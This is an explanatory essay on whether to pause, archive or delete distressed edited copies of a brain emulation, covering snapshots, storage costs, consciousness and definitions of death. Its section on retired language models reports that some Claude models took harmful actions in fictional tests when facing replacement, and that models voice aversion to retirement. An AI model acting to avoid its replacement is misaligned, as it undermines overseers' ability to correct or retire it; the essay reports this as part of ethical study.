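# Pausing, archiving or deleting failed brain emulation variants

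## The choice and what it assumes

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a mind on a computer. A team would scan a brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model whose parts interact as the brain's parts did. Nobody has done this with a human brain. An emulation would be a stored program as well as a mind, so its operators could copy it, edit the copy, run it and stop it. Some edits would go badly, and someone would then have to decide what to do with the edited copy.

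Suppose a laboratory runs the emulation of a volunteer and wants to give it a better memory. The engineers make a copy, strengthen the connections that they think fix new memories in place, and start it. The copy does well on the first tests, then begins to panic. It cannot say what it fears, nothing the staff tell it helps, and an hour later the panic is as bad as before. The operators stop the run. They still have the original emulation, unharmed, and a record of the copy, which was terrified when it was stopped. They can keep the record ready for a restart next week, put it in storage in the hope that somebody will learn to undo the damage, or erase it.

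The base emulation is the one the engineers copied, and a variant is an edited copy of it. A failed variant is one that the operators halted because the edit left it distressed or seriously impaired.

### Why edits would often fail

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory itself or report that it had none. The difference matters for the panicking variant because whatever produces panic in an emulation is a copy of what produces it in a person, while a diary model could print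 frightened sentences simply because frightened people write them.

Proponents of brain emulation hope to copy a brain without a theory of how the whole brain gives rise to thought. They assume that builders need to know only the component parts and how they interact, which the philosopher Anders Sandberg calls "nonorganicism". Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, identifies this as much of the method's appeal. It is also the reason to expect trial and error, because a team without such a theory could not predict what an edit would do and would have to run the variant to find out.

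Even very small nervous systems are hard to read in this way. In 1986 researchers mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but Mandelbaum wrote that they still had little idea what the connections were for. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic because models built on the worm's wiring now reproduce particular behaviours, though they also list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

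Edits would be hard to confine as well. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond, can switch a whole circuit on or off, and in the worm they act on every neuron and synapse. An engineer who adjusts a memory circuit may well change the emulation's level of alarm too. Because copies would presumably cost little compared with the first scan, a laboratory could try hundreds of edits on one base emulation. Nobody knows what share would fail, but if one in ten did, five hundred edits would leave fifty failed variants.

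Some philosophers would stop the work before it reached that point. According to Gizmodo, Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that developing software able to suffer would be deeply unethical, comparing it to engineering infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study them. The comparison fits edited variants uncomfortably well. But a ban on making failed variants doesn't help someone who already has one decide whether to pause, archive or delete it.

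### Pause, archive and deletion

All three options begin with a halted run. They differ in what the operators do with the snapshot, which is a complete record of the variant's state at one moment. A computer could resume the variant from this record.

When operators pause a variant, they keep its snapshot and set a time for a restart or a review. They might allow two days to find out whether a small adjustment would calm the variant. When they archive a variant, they keep the snapshot in long-term storage and set no date for running it again. Both are forms of suspension, and an operator can reverse either by loading the snapshot if it is intact and a suitable machine still exists. Deletion means erasing every snapshot of the variant, so that nobody can recover its individual state from storage. If a laboratory wipes its main server but forgets a backup at another site, the variant is still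 archived, with nobody responsible for it.

Pausing a variant creates modest duties for people who are still around. They must keep the snapshot safe, hold the review on the scheduled day, and decide what happens to the variant. If nobody holds the review that day, the pause becomes an archive through neglect.

An archived variant needs a custodian, a person or body responsible for it for as long as the snapshot lasts, which may be longer than the laboratory does. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) discusses Sandberg's point that anybody with access to the system can erase or change an emulation, or copy it without detection. He compares the emulation's dependence on others to a very small child's, except that it might last for the emulation's whole existence. A suspended variant is worse off than a running one because it cannot notice a wrong or object to it.

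Deletion ends those duties, since nobody has to guard a deleted variant and nobody can revive it into the same panic. The operators remain responsible for the decision, and they cannot reverse it if a colleague finds a repair a year later.

### Sandberg's dilemma

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) posed the problem for human emulations in general. He argued that if ethics forbids pulling the plug on a biological human in the same condition, "we are forbidden from doing the same to the emulation" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Sandberg added that laboratories might then accumulate large numbers of emulation "patients" that use significant resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a "cure".

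He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that such patients could also come from early brain scans, which might be flawed and yield brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". The duty seems stronger for a failed variant, because the laboratory copied a healthy emulation and damaged the copy by deliberately editing it in an experiment.

Sandberg's conditional gives an emulation no more protection than medicine gives its human counterpart. Doctors do withdraw life support from some patients, and the conditional does not rule out the equivalent for an emulation in the same condition. Whether a panicking variant could ever qualify depends on the criteria for euthanasia and for withdrawing treatment.

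"Pulling the plug" is also ambiguous. Switching off the ventilator of a patient who cannot breathe without it ends the patient's life, but cutting the power to an emulation only suspends it if the snapshot is safe. So someone could accept the whole analogy with human patients, conclude that deletion is wrong, and still think it acceptable to stop the run. The accumulating "patients" would then be stored records, presumably far cheaper to keep than running minds. Sandberg did not endorse this option, and Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether scientists may store damaged emulations while they try to make a better version.

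If suspending a variant does it no harm, the only remaining problem is the cost of storage. But if archiving a mind that nobody will ever wake is a slow way of letting it die, the dilemma is nearly as serious as before, and the laboratory has only avoided acknowledging it.

### Whether a variant would be conscious

All of this assumes that a failed variant can be wronged. Sandberg, who does not claim to know that emulations would be conscious, proposes that we assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. For a human emulation, that means taking its suffering as seriously as a human's.

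He gave his reasons in a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*. He argues that because there is no agreed account of consciousness, or of what makes something matter morally, people should gather information, hedge, and avoid actions they might regret. He also thinks that laboratory incentives discourage this caution. Researchers who regard their model as "just a simulation" have less work and fewer conflicts, and once they have decided that a system does not matter, they become motivated to keep believing it.

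The rule clearly requires the operators to stop the failed variant's panic, but it doesn't settle whether they should then keep the snapshot. Avoiding regret seems to favour keeping it, because they can delete it later but can't recover it once it is deleted. However, keeping it is also risky, since a careless or malicious person might run it again unrepaired. And operators who kept every snapshot as a precaution would build up the population of incurable patients that worried Sandberg.

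The main reason to doubt that emulations would be conscious is a theory that copying the brain's organisation is not enough. Mandelbaum sorts the major theories of consciousness into three kinds. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a further thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, and software could in principle do the same things. The biological theory instead ties consciousness to the particular hardware of the brain, specifically to the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If that is right, a perfect software model of a panicking brain might show every outward sign of panic without feeling anything.

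Part of the case for the biological theory comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who draws on a well-known type of experiment. Subjects briefly see three rows of four letters. After the letters disappear, a cue picks out one row, and subjects can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can still name only three or four letters from the whole array. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve letters but could access only a few, so consciousness cannot be the same thing as availability for report. Other researchers dispute this reading. Even if Block is right, the experiment is stronger evidence against certain theories that define consciousness by its function than it is for the biological theory. Mandelbaum writes that nobody is in a position to call the biological theory true, but that it remains one of the few live candidates.

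Mandelbaum's second argument is a weaker objection to the idea of a conscious variant. It is that a wiring diagram omits neuromodulators and hormones. Drugs that act on those chemicals change people's moods without rewiring their brains, so a model of the wiring alone would leave out part of the mind. That seems correct, but a more detailed model could include these chemicals, and the scale Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade emulations goes up to interacting neuromodulator systems with feedback. Mandelbaum replies that each added level of detail makes an emulation harder, perhaps impossible, to build. That difficulty affects whether failed variants will ever exist, but it is no reason to think that a variant, once built, would feel nothing.

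Sandberg told Live Science that asking a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain would start to provide philosophically relevant information. The answer might be less informative than he hopes, because an emulation reproduces the causes of human speech. If the person emulated would answer yes, the emulation should too, whether or not the biological theory is true.

If emulations are not conscious, the problem mostly goes away. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper on the moral weight of copied emulations, says in one line that they would then presumably have no ethical weight. Operators could delete a failed variant as they would any faulty build. Sandberg, however, describes himself in the blog post as agnostic on whether a thing needs experience to matter morally. Still, few people would keep a panicking variant in storage for decades because of that doubt alone. The choice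 is serious because the variant may be conscious, so the discussion below assumes that it is.

Suppose too that the operators have read the variant's state correctly. Distress in an emulation is hard to detect, and an edit that damaged speech or expression could hide the distress it caused. In the memory experiment, the variant said it was terrified and acted like it, and the staff believed it.

### How far brain emulation has come

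No laboratory is close to having such a variant. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The best results come from small animals. Researchers have complete, proofread wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, and whole-brain models have successfully predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is of similar size, which is less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully proofread 104 neurons.

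Lack of data on how any particular brain works is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Teams have already run feasibility tests that simulate simplified neurons at close to the scale of the human brain. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, even in the worm, and datasets that combine structure and activity from the same individual are very rare. Researchers also do not know which biological details a faithful emulation would need. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, in which six of its researchers give their views, still describes the whole process as hypothetical.

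## Stopping the run and saving the variant

The operators of the panicking memory variant can end the panic in a fraction of a second by stopping the computation. Saving the variant takes longer, because they have to halt every process at the same step, write the variant's state to storage, and check the record without running it before they free the machines for other work. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off or another program overwrites it, so an operator who frees the machines before checking the record may delete the variant by accident.

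### Halting at one moment

A brain changes continuously, but software updates a digital emulation in small timesteps, computing the state of every neuron at each one. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that the state of such a system is typically well defined only before and after each update. The operators therefore have to halt the variant between updates.

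That would be easy on one computer. A human emulation would probably need many, and all of them have to stop between the same two jumps. Suppose one machine runs neuron A, another runs neuron B, and A sends B a signal. If the operators record A's machine just before A fires and B's machine just after the signal arrives, B will receive the signal twice when the variant resumes. If they record A's machine after it fires and B's before the signal arrives, B will never receive it. One stray signal would hardly matter, but a badly timed halt would duplicate or drop signals all over the brain, and the variant might have something like a seizure when it resumes. The record also has to include any signals that were still travelling when the clock stopped.

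Copying a variant while it runs would cause the same trouble on a larger scale. Assuming a snapshot of 100 terabytes (TB) and a storage system that accepts 100 gigabytes a second, the copy would take about 17 minutes and would mix states from across that period. Halting the variant first avoids this and keeps the panic from continuing while the staff work.

The operators can check the copy with a checksum, a short number computed from the whole contents of a file. Changing even one digit of the file almost always changes the checksum, so if the checksums from working memory and storage match, the copy is almost certainly faithful. The operators can also load the record on a second machine, without starting the simulation, to confirm that every connection leads to an existing neuron and that no value is physically absurd.

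These checks would not reveal that the engineers forgot to save something. If their software never saved the level of a stress hormone, the checksums would still match. Programmers usually catch such omissions by restarting from the record and seeing whether the program continues as it would have done, but restarting a failed variant would cause it more panic. It would be better to run this test before the experiment, on the unedited base emulation, if the base agrees. The test would then cover everything except variables that the edit introduced.

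A custodian can also test the variant's own record almost without running the variant. Before freeing the machines, the operators save its state at two successive timesteps. The custodian can later load the earlier state, compute a single step, and compare the result with the later state. With a timestep of a tenth of a millisecond, it's hard to believe the variant would feel anything. But the check would miss any value left out of the record that takes longer than one step to have an effect, as a hormone level might well do.

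### What a snapshot has to hold

The operators are saving a program, so they do not have to know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Whatever variables its builders included, the snapshot must hold every value the software will read at its next step, along with anything else the software needs to run.

| Part of the snapshot | What it holds | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
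| Slow structure | Which neurons connect, how strongly, and the type of each cell | The variant's memories and character disappear |
| Fast state | Voltages, ion concentrations, levels of neuromodulators, signals in transit | The variant loses its train of thought and perhaps its most recent memories |
| Body and environment | Posture, heartbeat, hormones, the simulated room | The variant resumes in a body or a place that does not match its last moment |
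| Random-number state | The seed, and how far through its sequence the generator has got | The variant resumes normally but takes a different course |
| Software and settings | The exact program, its timestep and its numerical precision | The record may be unreadable, or the variant may behave differently |

Emulations use random numbers because some biological processes, such as the opening of ion channels, are partly random. Software usually generates these numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The seed makes little difference to a variant's welfare, but nobody can reproduce a run exactly without it.

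The simulation settings are easier to overlook. Linssen and Koene point out that too large a timestep can make simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony, which fades as the timestep shrinks. Some models store each value in 64 bits and others in eight or fewer. A custodian who loaded an old snapshot into a newer or less demanding program could therefore change the variant unintentionally, and might then blame the original edit for whatever went wrong.

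Hardware can also make a variant difficult to save. Linssen and Koene expect that some emulations might depend so closely on specialised chips that moving them to another operator would be difficult. Analogue chips, which represent values as continuous electrical quantities, also have noise and small differences between components, so reading out their exact state might be impossible. A laboratory that expects to archive its failures has a good reason to run its variants on ordinary digital machines.

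Surgery in which doctors cool a patient until electrical activity in the brain stops offers some evidence on whether saving the slow structure would be enough. Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death*, a page by advocates of freezing the dead for possible revival, reports that people have recovered without neurological harm from cooling to 18°C, and in one case to 9°C. So memory and character apparently do not depend on unbroken electrical activity. But cooling leaves much of the brain's chemistry in place, and an operator who saved only the wiring and the connection strengths would lose that chemistry.

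This matters a good deal for the memory variant, which had existed for only a little over an hour. Stabilising a new memory depends on protein synthesis and chemical signalling inside cells, and any memory not yet stabilised when the run stopped would probably be lost. A record of the variant's slow structure might therefore preserve a lifetime of memories from the base but almost nothing of what happened to the variant itself, although the edit was supposed to make memories stabilise faster.

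Losing the fast state would let the variant wake without a panic already under way, but the panic would probably start again because the edit that caused it is in the connection strengths. An engineer trying to repair the variant would also lose the best evidence of which circuits were driving the panic. If the operators save both parts, a later custodian can still choose to load only the slow one.

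### How much storage the variants need

The 100 TB figure is the top of the 10 to 100 TB range that AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives as the common view among computational neuroscientists. It comes from a crude calculation that allows one byte for each of about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. AI Impacts' own count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would give 180 to 320 TB by the same method, and published guesses run from 1 TB to 2.5 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes).

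A working emulation could need more storage than this, because it has to track more than memories. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron in a simulated mouse brain. At the same rate, a human brain with roughly 100 billion neurons would need 1.5 to 3 petabytes, or 15 to 30 times the assumed figure. Their estimate of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) is for microscope images of a whole human brain. A laboratory would need those images to build the base emulation, but not to resume a variant.

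At 100 TB each, 1,000 complete snapshots take up 100 PB. But variants of one base start out nearly identical, so the laboratory could store the base once and keep only each variant's differences from it. If the differences are 1 per cent of the record, each variant needs 1 TB, and the total is 100 TB for the base plus 1,000 TB for the variants, or 1.1 PB.

The storage costs in the table are based on an assumed round price of $50 per terabyte per year, not a supplier's rate. A different price would not change the ratio between the rows.

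| Share of the record that differs from the base | Storage for 1,000 variants | Yearly cost at $50 per TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.1 PB | $55,000 |
| 10 per cent | 10.1 PB | $505,000 |
| 50 per cent | 50.1 PB | $2.5 million |
| Complete snapshots | 100 PB | $5 million |

On these assumptions, a complete snapshot costs $5,000 a year to keep, and a variant stored as a 1 per cent difference costs about $55. If a snapshot needs 3 PB, both costs rise thirtyfold, to $150,000 a year for a complete snapshot. Storing failed variants is therefore cheap only if the differences stay small.

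The differences between a variant and its base would grow as the variant lived. A variant that learns changes the strengths of its connections, and in the most detailed emulations it also grows new connections and prunes old ones. Its fast state diverges from the base's within moments. If the custodian wants an exact record, even a change in the last digit of a value counts as a difference. The file also has to record where each change belongs. If 1 per cent of the synapses change, scattered across the brain, recording their positions could roughly double the size of the file. Storing only the differences would take little space for a variant that panicked and stopped within an hour, but it might save hardly any space for one that deteriorated over five years.

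Storing differences also creates a new danger, because a difference file is useless without the base. If the base were lost, corrupted, or erased because the volunteer had withdrawn consent, all 1,000 variants would be lost. The obvious precaution is to keep several copies. Three copies of everything would take 3.3 PB, still about a thirtieth of the space needed for one set of complete snapshots.

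### Running a deleted variant back into existence

An operator could use even less storage by deleting the variant's state and keeping only instructions for remaking it. A digital computer that starts from the same numbers and performs the same operations in the same order will get the same result. So the operator could load the base as it was when the engineers copied it, apply the same edit, restore the random seeds, and feed in a log of everything the variant saw and heard, each item at its original timestep. After the same number of steps, the program would reach the state in which the variant stopped. Programmers call this deterministic replay.

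The replay instructions would take up much less space than the difference file. If sight and sound came to 10 megabytes a second, an hour's log would be 36 gigabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for the difference file. But the replay could easily diverge from the original run. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which a group of machines adds them up. A difference in the last digit could grow until a neuron fired in one run but not in the other. To prevent this, the software would have to fix the order of every operation. Exact replay would not work at all on noisy analogue chips.

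The more serious problem with replay is that the computer must compute every earlier minute of the run to reach the last one. If the variant was conscious the first time, the replay would contain the same hour of terror. Running it a hundred times faster would shorten it to 36 seconds of laboratory time, but the variant would go through the same states. Someone who thinks an exact repetition adds no new suffering might not object, but it would be reckless to rely on that view to save a terabyte. Replay could still be useful if an engineer stopped it before the panic began.

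Replay also makes it harder to know when a laboratory has deleted a variant. Scientists have good reasons to keep what another team would need to reproduce an experiment, which here means the base, the edit, the seeds and the log. A laboratory that wiped every snapshot but kept those four things could still get the variant back. To make the deletion final, it would also have to destroy the log or the seeds. A later run with the same edit would then produce a similar variant, probably with a similar panic, but not the original variant.

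### When erasure is final

Cryonics advocates store people whom doctors have already declared dead, so they needed another test for whether a person is beyond recovery. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed one, arguing in *Information-Theoretic Death* that a person can in principle be restored as long as the structures that encode memory and personality have not been "irretrievably obliterated". By this criterion, a person is dead when damage has made those structures unrecognisable. Merkle's example of a reliable method is to burn the structure and stir the ashes, as people do to destroy classified documents.

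The criterion fits stored variants well because it depends on what information remains, not on whether anything is running. By this standard, a halted variant is not dead if an intact snapshot or even a forgotten backup survives, though a variant recovered from a backup would lack whatever happened after the backup was made. Deleting the files may not make the variant dead either, since many systems only mark the space as free and leave the data in place until it is overwritten.

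It is harder to say whether a variant has been deleted if the laboratory encrypts the snapshot and then destroys the only key. The encrypted data still exist, and in principle someone could recover the snapshot by trying every possible key, but a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many to try. A strict reader of Merkle might say that the information survives, but for practical purposes the variant is gone unless somebody finds a flaw in the encryption. Operators who want to be certain would need to overwrite the data as well.

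Merkle's wording also has an odd implication for edited copies. Nearly all of a young variant's memory and personality came from the base, which still exists. If those are what matter, erasing the variant destroys only an edit and an hour of experience. Operators can use the criterion to determine when the variant's individual state has become unrecoverable, but Merkle did not design it to answer whether losing that state amounts to a death.

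*Defining Death*, a page on brain preservation, instead proposes that death is the irreversible loss of the information in a person's brain "that they value". Whether a variant dies would then depend on what it values. A variant that would gladly forget its hour of panic might lose nothing it valued, while another that had made a discovery or formed a friendship in that hour would lose something the base could not replace. The idea is appealing but hard to apply to a variant that was too frightened to say what it valued.

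### What AI developers already keep

The closest existing practice to archiving an emulation is storing retired language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

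Anthropic gave several reasons. In tests built around fictional scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Users grow attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. Anthropic's most speculative reason, by its own description, was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record the answers, but did not promise to act on them.

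This promise covers public releases and models in significant internal use, so it probably excludes an experimental version that engineers trained, found to be defective and dropped within a day. Such a version is the closest match to a failed emulation variant, and Anthropic remains free to delete it.

The promise also lasts only for the lifetime of the company, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic closes. He still thought the measures went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Weights are useless without the program that runs them, and the commitment does not mention that program.

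Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole retirement procedure. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and outside developers can request access. The model's interview answers included an interest in sharing its reflections, and the company then gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. The Decoder wrote in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* that the line between philosophical caution and marketing was getting blurrier.

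Opus 3 was an exception. Anthropic made no similar promise for later models because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly with their number. *Model deprecations* lists six more models that Anthropic retired between February and August 2026. It repeats the commitment to preserve weights and says the company hopes to make past models public again "at some point". In the terms used for variants, those models are archived, with no date for revival.

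OpenAI's users have not been able to get a comparable promise. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Outside developers kept access for the time being. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. In October *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that the company had not responded. Publishing the weights would make deletion almost impossible, but it would be a terrible way to preserve a distressed emulation, because anyone could then run it.

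Some critics think storing weights does not remove the main wrong. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, argue that retiring a model is wrong because it is wholly or partly irreversible. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many models, especially older Claude models, express strong aversion to their own retirement. Newer models express less, which Starlight suspects is a sign of unhealthy adaptation. Both patterns are hard to interpret, because training and the wording of a question can change what a model says about itself. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own interviews.

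### Whether saved weights save anyone

In *Model weight preservation*, the philosopher Bradford Saad welcomes Anthropic's commitment as a precedent, though he would prefer one with an exception for models too dangerous to keep. His more basic doubt is whether preserving weights helps any mind survive. He imagines learning that someone will preserve his DNA after his death and use it to create people with exactly his genes, who will lead flourishing lives. He would not expect to wake up as one of them, and their happiness would not compensate him for anything he had suffered. Like stored DNA, stored weights may produce more individuals of the same kind without bringing back anyone who existed before.

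One objection is that weights encode most of a model's psychology, whereas DNA does not encode a person's. Saad concedes this difference but asks us to suppose that a distant galaxy contains someone with his genes and a psychology just like his. He would not survive just because that person did, so a matching psychology is not enough for survival.

Saving a language model's weights may not preserve a subject of experience, partly because of how developers run these models. Many machines hold copies of the same weights and conduct separate conversations. If there is a subject of experience here at all, it might be the model on one machine, or the chain of machines that carries one conversation. Either could end while the weights remained in storage. The stored copy and the copy that conducted the conversation have a common source, but neither came from the other, so they are more like siblings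 than like earlier and later stages of one individual.

The comparison with DNA fails for a full emulation snapshot because the snapshot holds the variant's psychology. It also holds the fast state, including the thought under way when the clock stopped, which is the sort of detail stored weights leave out. The double in the distant galaxy resembles Saad by coincidence, but the snapshot came directly from the variant. If the variant was terrified when it was halted, the resumed variant would be terrified for that reason. Saad considers the view that a mind survives if it causes something to share most of its psychology. On that view, the case for survival is much stronger for a resumed snapshot than for a set of weights.

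Saad's argument does apply to a laboratory that keeps the base and the edit but discards the record of the run. The laboratory can produce any number of new variants of the same type, but none of them will have been through the original variant's hour. The saved files relate to the deleted variant roughly as a language model's weights relate to a finished conversation. A snapshot is more like a copy of the weights together with the conversation and the temporary values that the model computed during it. Saad mentions saving such material but sets it aside, partly because it adds so little psychology to what the weights already hold, and partly because it raises problems with users' data.

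One of Saad's doubts applies fully to emulations. A mind may belong to the particular hardware that runs it, as many people think a person belongs to a particular brain. Saad points out that anyone who doubts that a person could survive uploading also has reason to doubt that an AI system could survive a move to new hardware. Three chatbots he asked estimated that preserving every machine that runs a model would cost six to eight orders of magnitude more than storing one copy of the weights, which they put at under $100 a year. These are rough guesses, but the gap is so large that preserving the machines would be far too expensive even if the guesses were well off.

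Operators would routinely move a healthy emulation between machines for repairs. On the hardware view, each move would end one mind and start another, even though the emulation would notice nothing and would remember the day before. Most people who accept that emulations can be conscious will probably reject that conclusion. Anyone who accepts it must also conclude that the memory variant ended when the operators gave its machines to another job, even if they had saved its state perfectly.

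## What suspension and deletion each take from the variant

Some evidence on whether a variant would survive a halt comes from patients who have had the cooling surgery mentioned earlier.

### Patients whose brains have stopped

Surgeons who repair the arch of the aorta, the body's main artery, sometimes have to stop the patient's blood flow. In this technique, called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they cool the patient first because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. The EEG (a recording of brain activity from the scalp) is flat in 60 per cent of patients at 18°C and 99 per cent at 12.5°C, according to WFSA's *Cardiothoracic Anaesthesia*, a teaching text for anaesthetists. *Cerebral protection*, by Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew, reports that during rewarming EEG activity returns in bursts at about 21°C and becomes continuous at about 30°C.

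Patients who wake after circulatory arrest seem to be the same people as before. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues surveyed 29 patients with mentally demanding jobs whose circulation had stopped for between 17 and 54 minutes, with only cold to protect the brain. The patients and someone who knew them well, usually a spouse, rated changes since the operation on a scale where 1 meant much worse, 3 meant "not much change" and 5 meant much improved. The patients' ratings averaged 3.01 and the informants' 3.00. For patients who had aortic surgery without the arrest, the averages were 3.09 and 3.03. Sixteen of the 45 patients who received the questionnaire did not reply, and perhaps they had done worse. A questionnaire will also miss small losses, but a spouse would surely notice if the patient had come home with no memories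 or a different character.

Formal tests show more damage. In *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (&lt;20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that about 40 per cent of 170 patients had declined in at least one of five areas of cognition four weeks after surgery. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial these patients came from, *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023), reports that patients lost grey matter and cortical thickness regardless of the temperature the surgeons used.

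It is hard to say how much of this the halt caused, because every patient in the trial had the arrest. A smaller study compared surgery with and without it. According to CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, 11 of 29 patients had deficits after surgery with the arrest, compared with 13 of 33 without it. The nearly identical rates suggest that much of the damage comes from heart surgery in general. The larger trial is also a poor test of a complete halt, because the surgeons kept some blood flowing to the brain and many patients were probably too warm for their brain activity to have stopped.

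Brain activity may not stop completely even in deeply cooled patients. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) reports usable EEG recordings from nine patients, three of whom showed slow waves during the arrest. All three recordings were flat just before and just after the arrest, so the waves may have been interference. The researchers also played the words "apple, pear, banana" to patients through headphones. None of the 35 patients they interviewed remembered the words, but three named the right fruits when asked for any three that came to mind. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of learning, but those are among the first fruits anyone would name.

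*Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) uses this kind of surgery to argue for mind uploading. Hayworth imagines a man with an aneurysm deep in his brain who refuses the operation because he believes that a person cannot come back after their brain has been inactive for an hour. The aneurysm bursts and kills him, and a few years later other patients are living normal lives after the same procedure. Hayworth is right that the man made a mistake.

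Hayworth then argues that a person's identity consists of memories, skills and habits of perception stored in the brain's connections, so a computer model built from a scan of those connections would be the same person. The surgery doesn't support this further step, because the patient wakes up with the same neurons in the same skull. It therefore doesn't count against the view that a mind belongs to its particular hardware.

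The evidence is therefore most useful for a variant that operators halt and restart on the same machine, and weaker for one that they load onto a new machine from storage. A halt is less worrying, though, because a digital emulation already stops between timesteps, and a pause only makes one of those gaps longer. The state after the gap still follows from the state before it by the same rule. If the variant survives gaps of a tenth of a millisecond, it is difficult to see why a gap of a week would end it.

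The medical risks of circulatory arrest don't apply to a snapshot either. A patient's brain cells slowly starve during the arrest, and *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the longest period doctors consider safe. An intact snapshot would be just as good after forty years.

### Alive, dead or neither

Tardigrades are tiny animals that can dry out, apparently stop all metabolism, and become active again when they get wet. In *What it is to die*, Gilmore uses a dried tardigrade called Grady to set out a paradox. Grady doesn't seem alive, because he isn't moving, eating or metabolising, but he doesn't seem dead either, because he is undamaged and will be active again in a few months. Yet people tend to assume that everything is either alive or dead.

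Gilmore gives up that last assumption. Toasters are neither alive nor dead, so there is nothing strange about a third status. He says that the philosopher Fred Feldman and several others also consider dried tardigrades neither alive nor dead. Steven Luper thinks they are still alive, because being capable of the relevant processes is enough for being alive. Gilmore replies that living is like digesting or breathing, and a thing isn't digesting merely because it could. He admits that this argument is far from conclusive.

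If Gilmore and Feldman are right, to die cannot mean just to stop living. Suppose another tardigrade, Greta, dries out, revives, and is later crushed by a rock. She stopped living when she dried out, but she did not die until the rock crushed her. On Gilmore's account, a thing dies once it is no longer undergoing the vital processes or capable of them. But he says in *When do things die?* that none of the repairs he considers for the simpler definition is completely satisfactory, partly because some living things divide in two.

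The same question arises for people. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, writes that a person in frozen suspended animation "seems neither alive nor dead".

Gilmore's reasoning still works for emulations if we replace metabolism with the running of mental processes, though a biologist might say that an emulation was never alive because it has no metabolism. A halted variant has stopped thinking but can be made to think again, so it has not died. This is true even though it would panic on waking, because a panicking mind still works.

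The comparison is shaky in one respect. A dried tardigrade contains all its own machinery and needs only water, whereas a snapshot needs a computer and somebody willing to load it. A sceptic could say that the file has no capacity to think and is just a set of instructions for building something that does. The best answer is probably that the file preserves everything specific to the variant and lacks only a suitable machine, and any such machine will do.

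Even if a paused variant is not alive, it does not follow that operators may treat it however they like. Gilmore points out that taking organs from a patient in suspended animation would presumably be no less wrong than taking them from a living one. Likewise, if erasing a running variant would be wrong, pausing it first would not make the erasure acceptable.

### What a long halt costs

A two-day pause takes very little from the variant. The variant does not experience the gap and, unlike a prisoner, does not age in that time, so it has as much life ahead of it as before.

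Other people's lives go on, however. The memory variant remembers the volunteer's partner and friends as its own. If a custodian wakes it after thirty years, some of them will have died, and the rest will have lived three decades that it knows nothing about. Its professional skills may be worthless. Even a perfect repair of the edit would not restore any of this. This lost time is a real harm of archiving, even though the variant never feels it passing.

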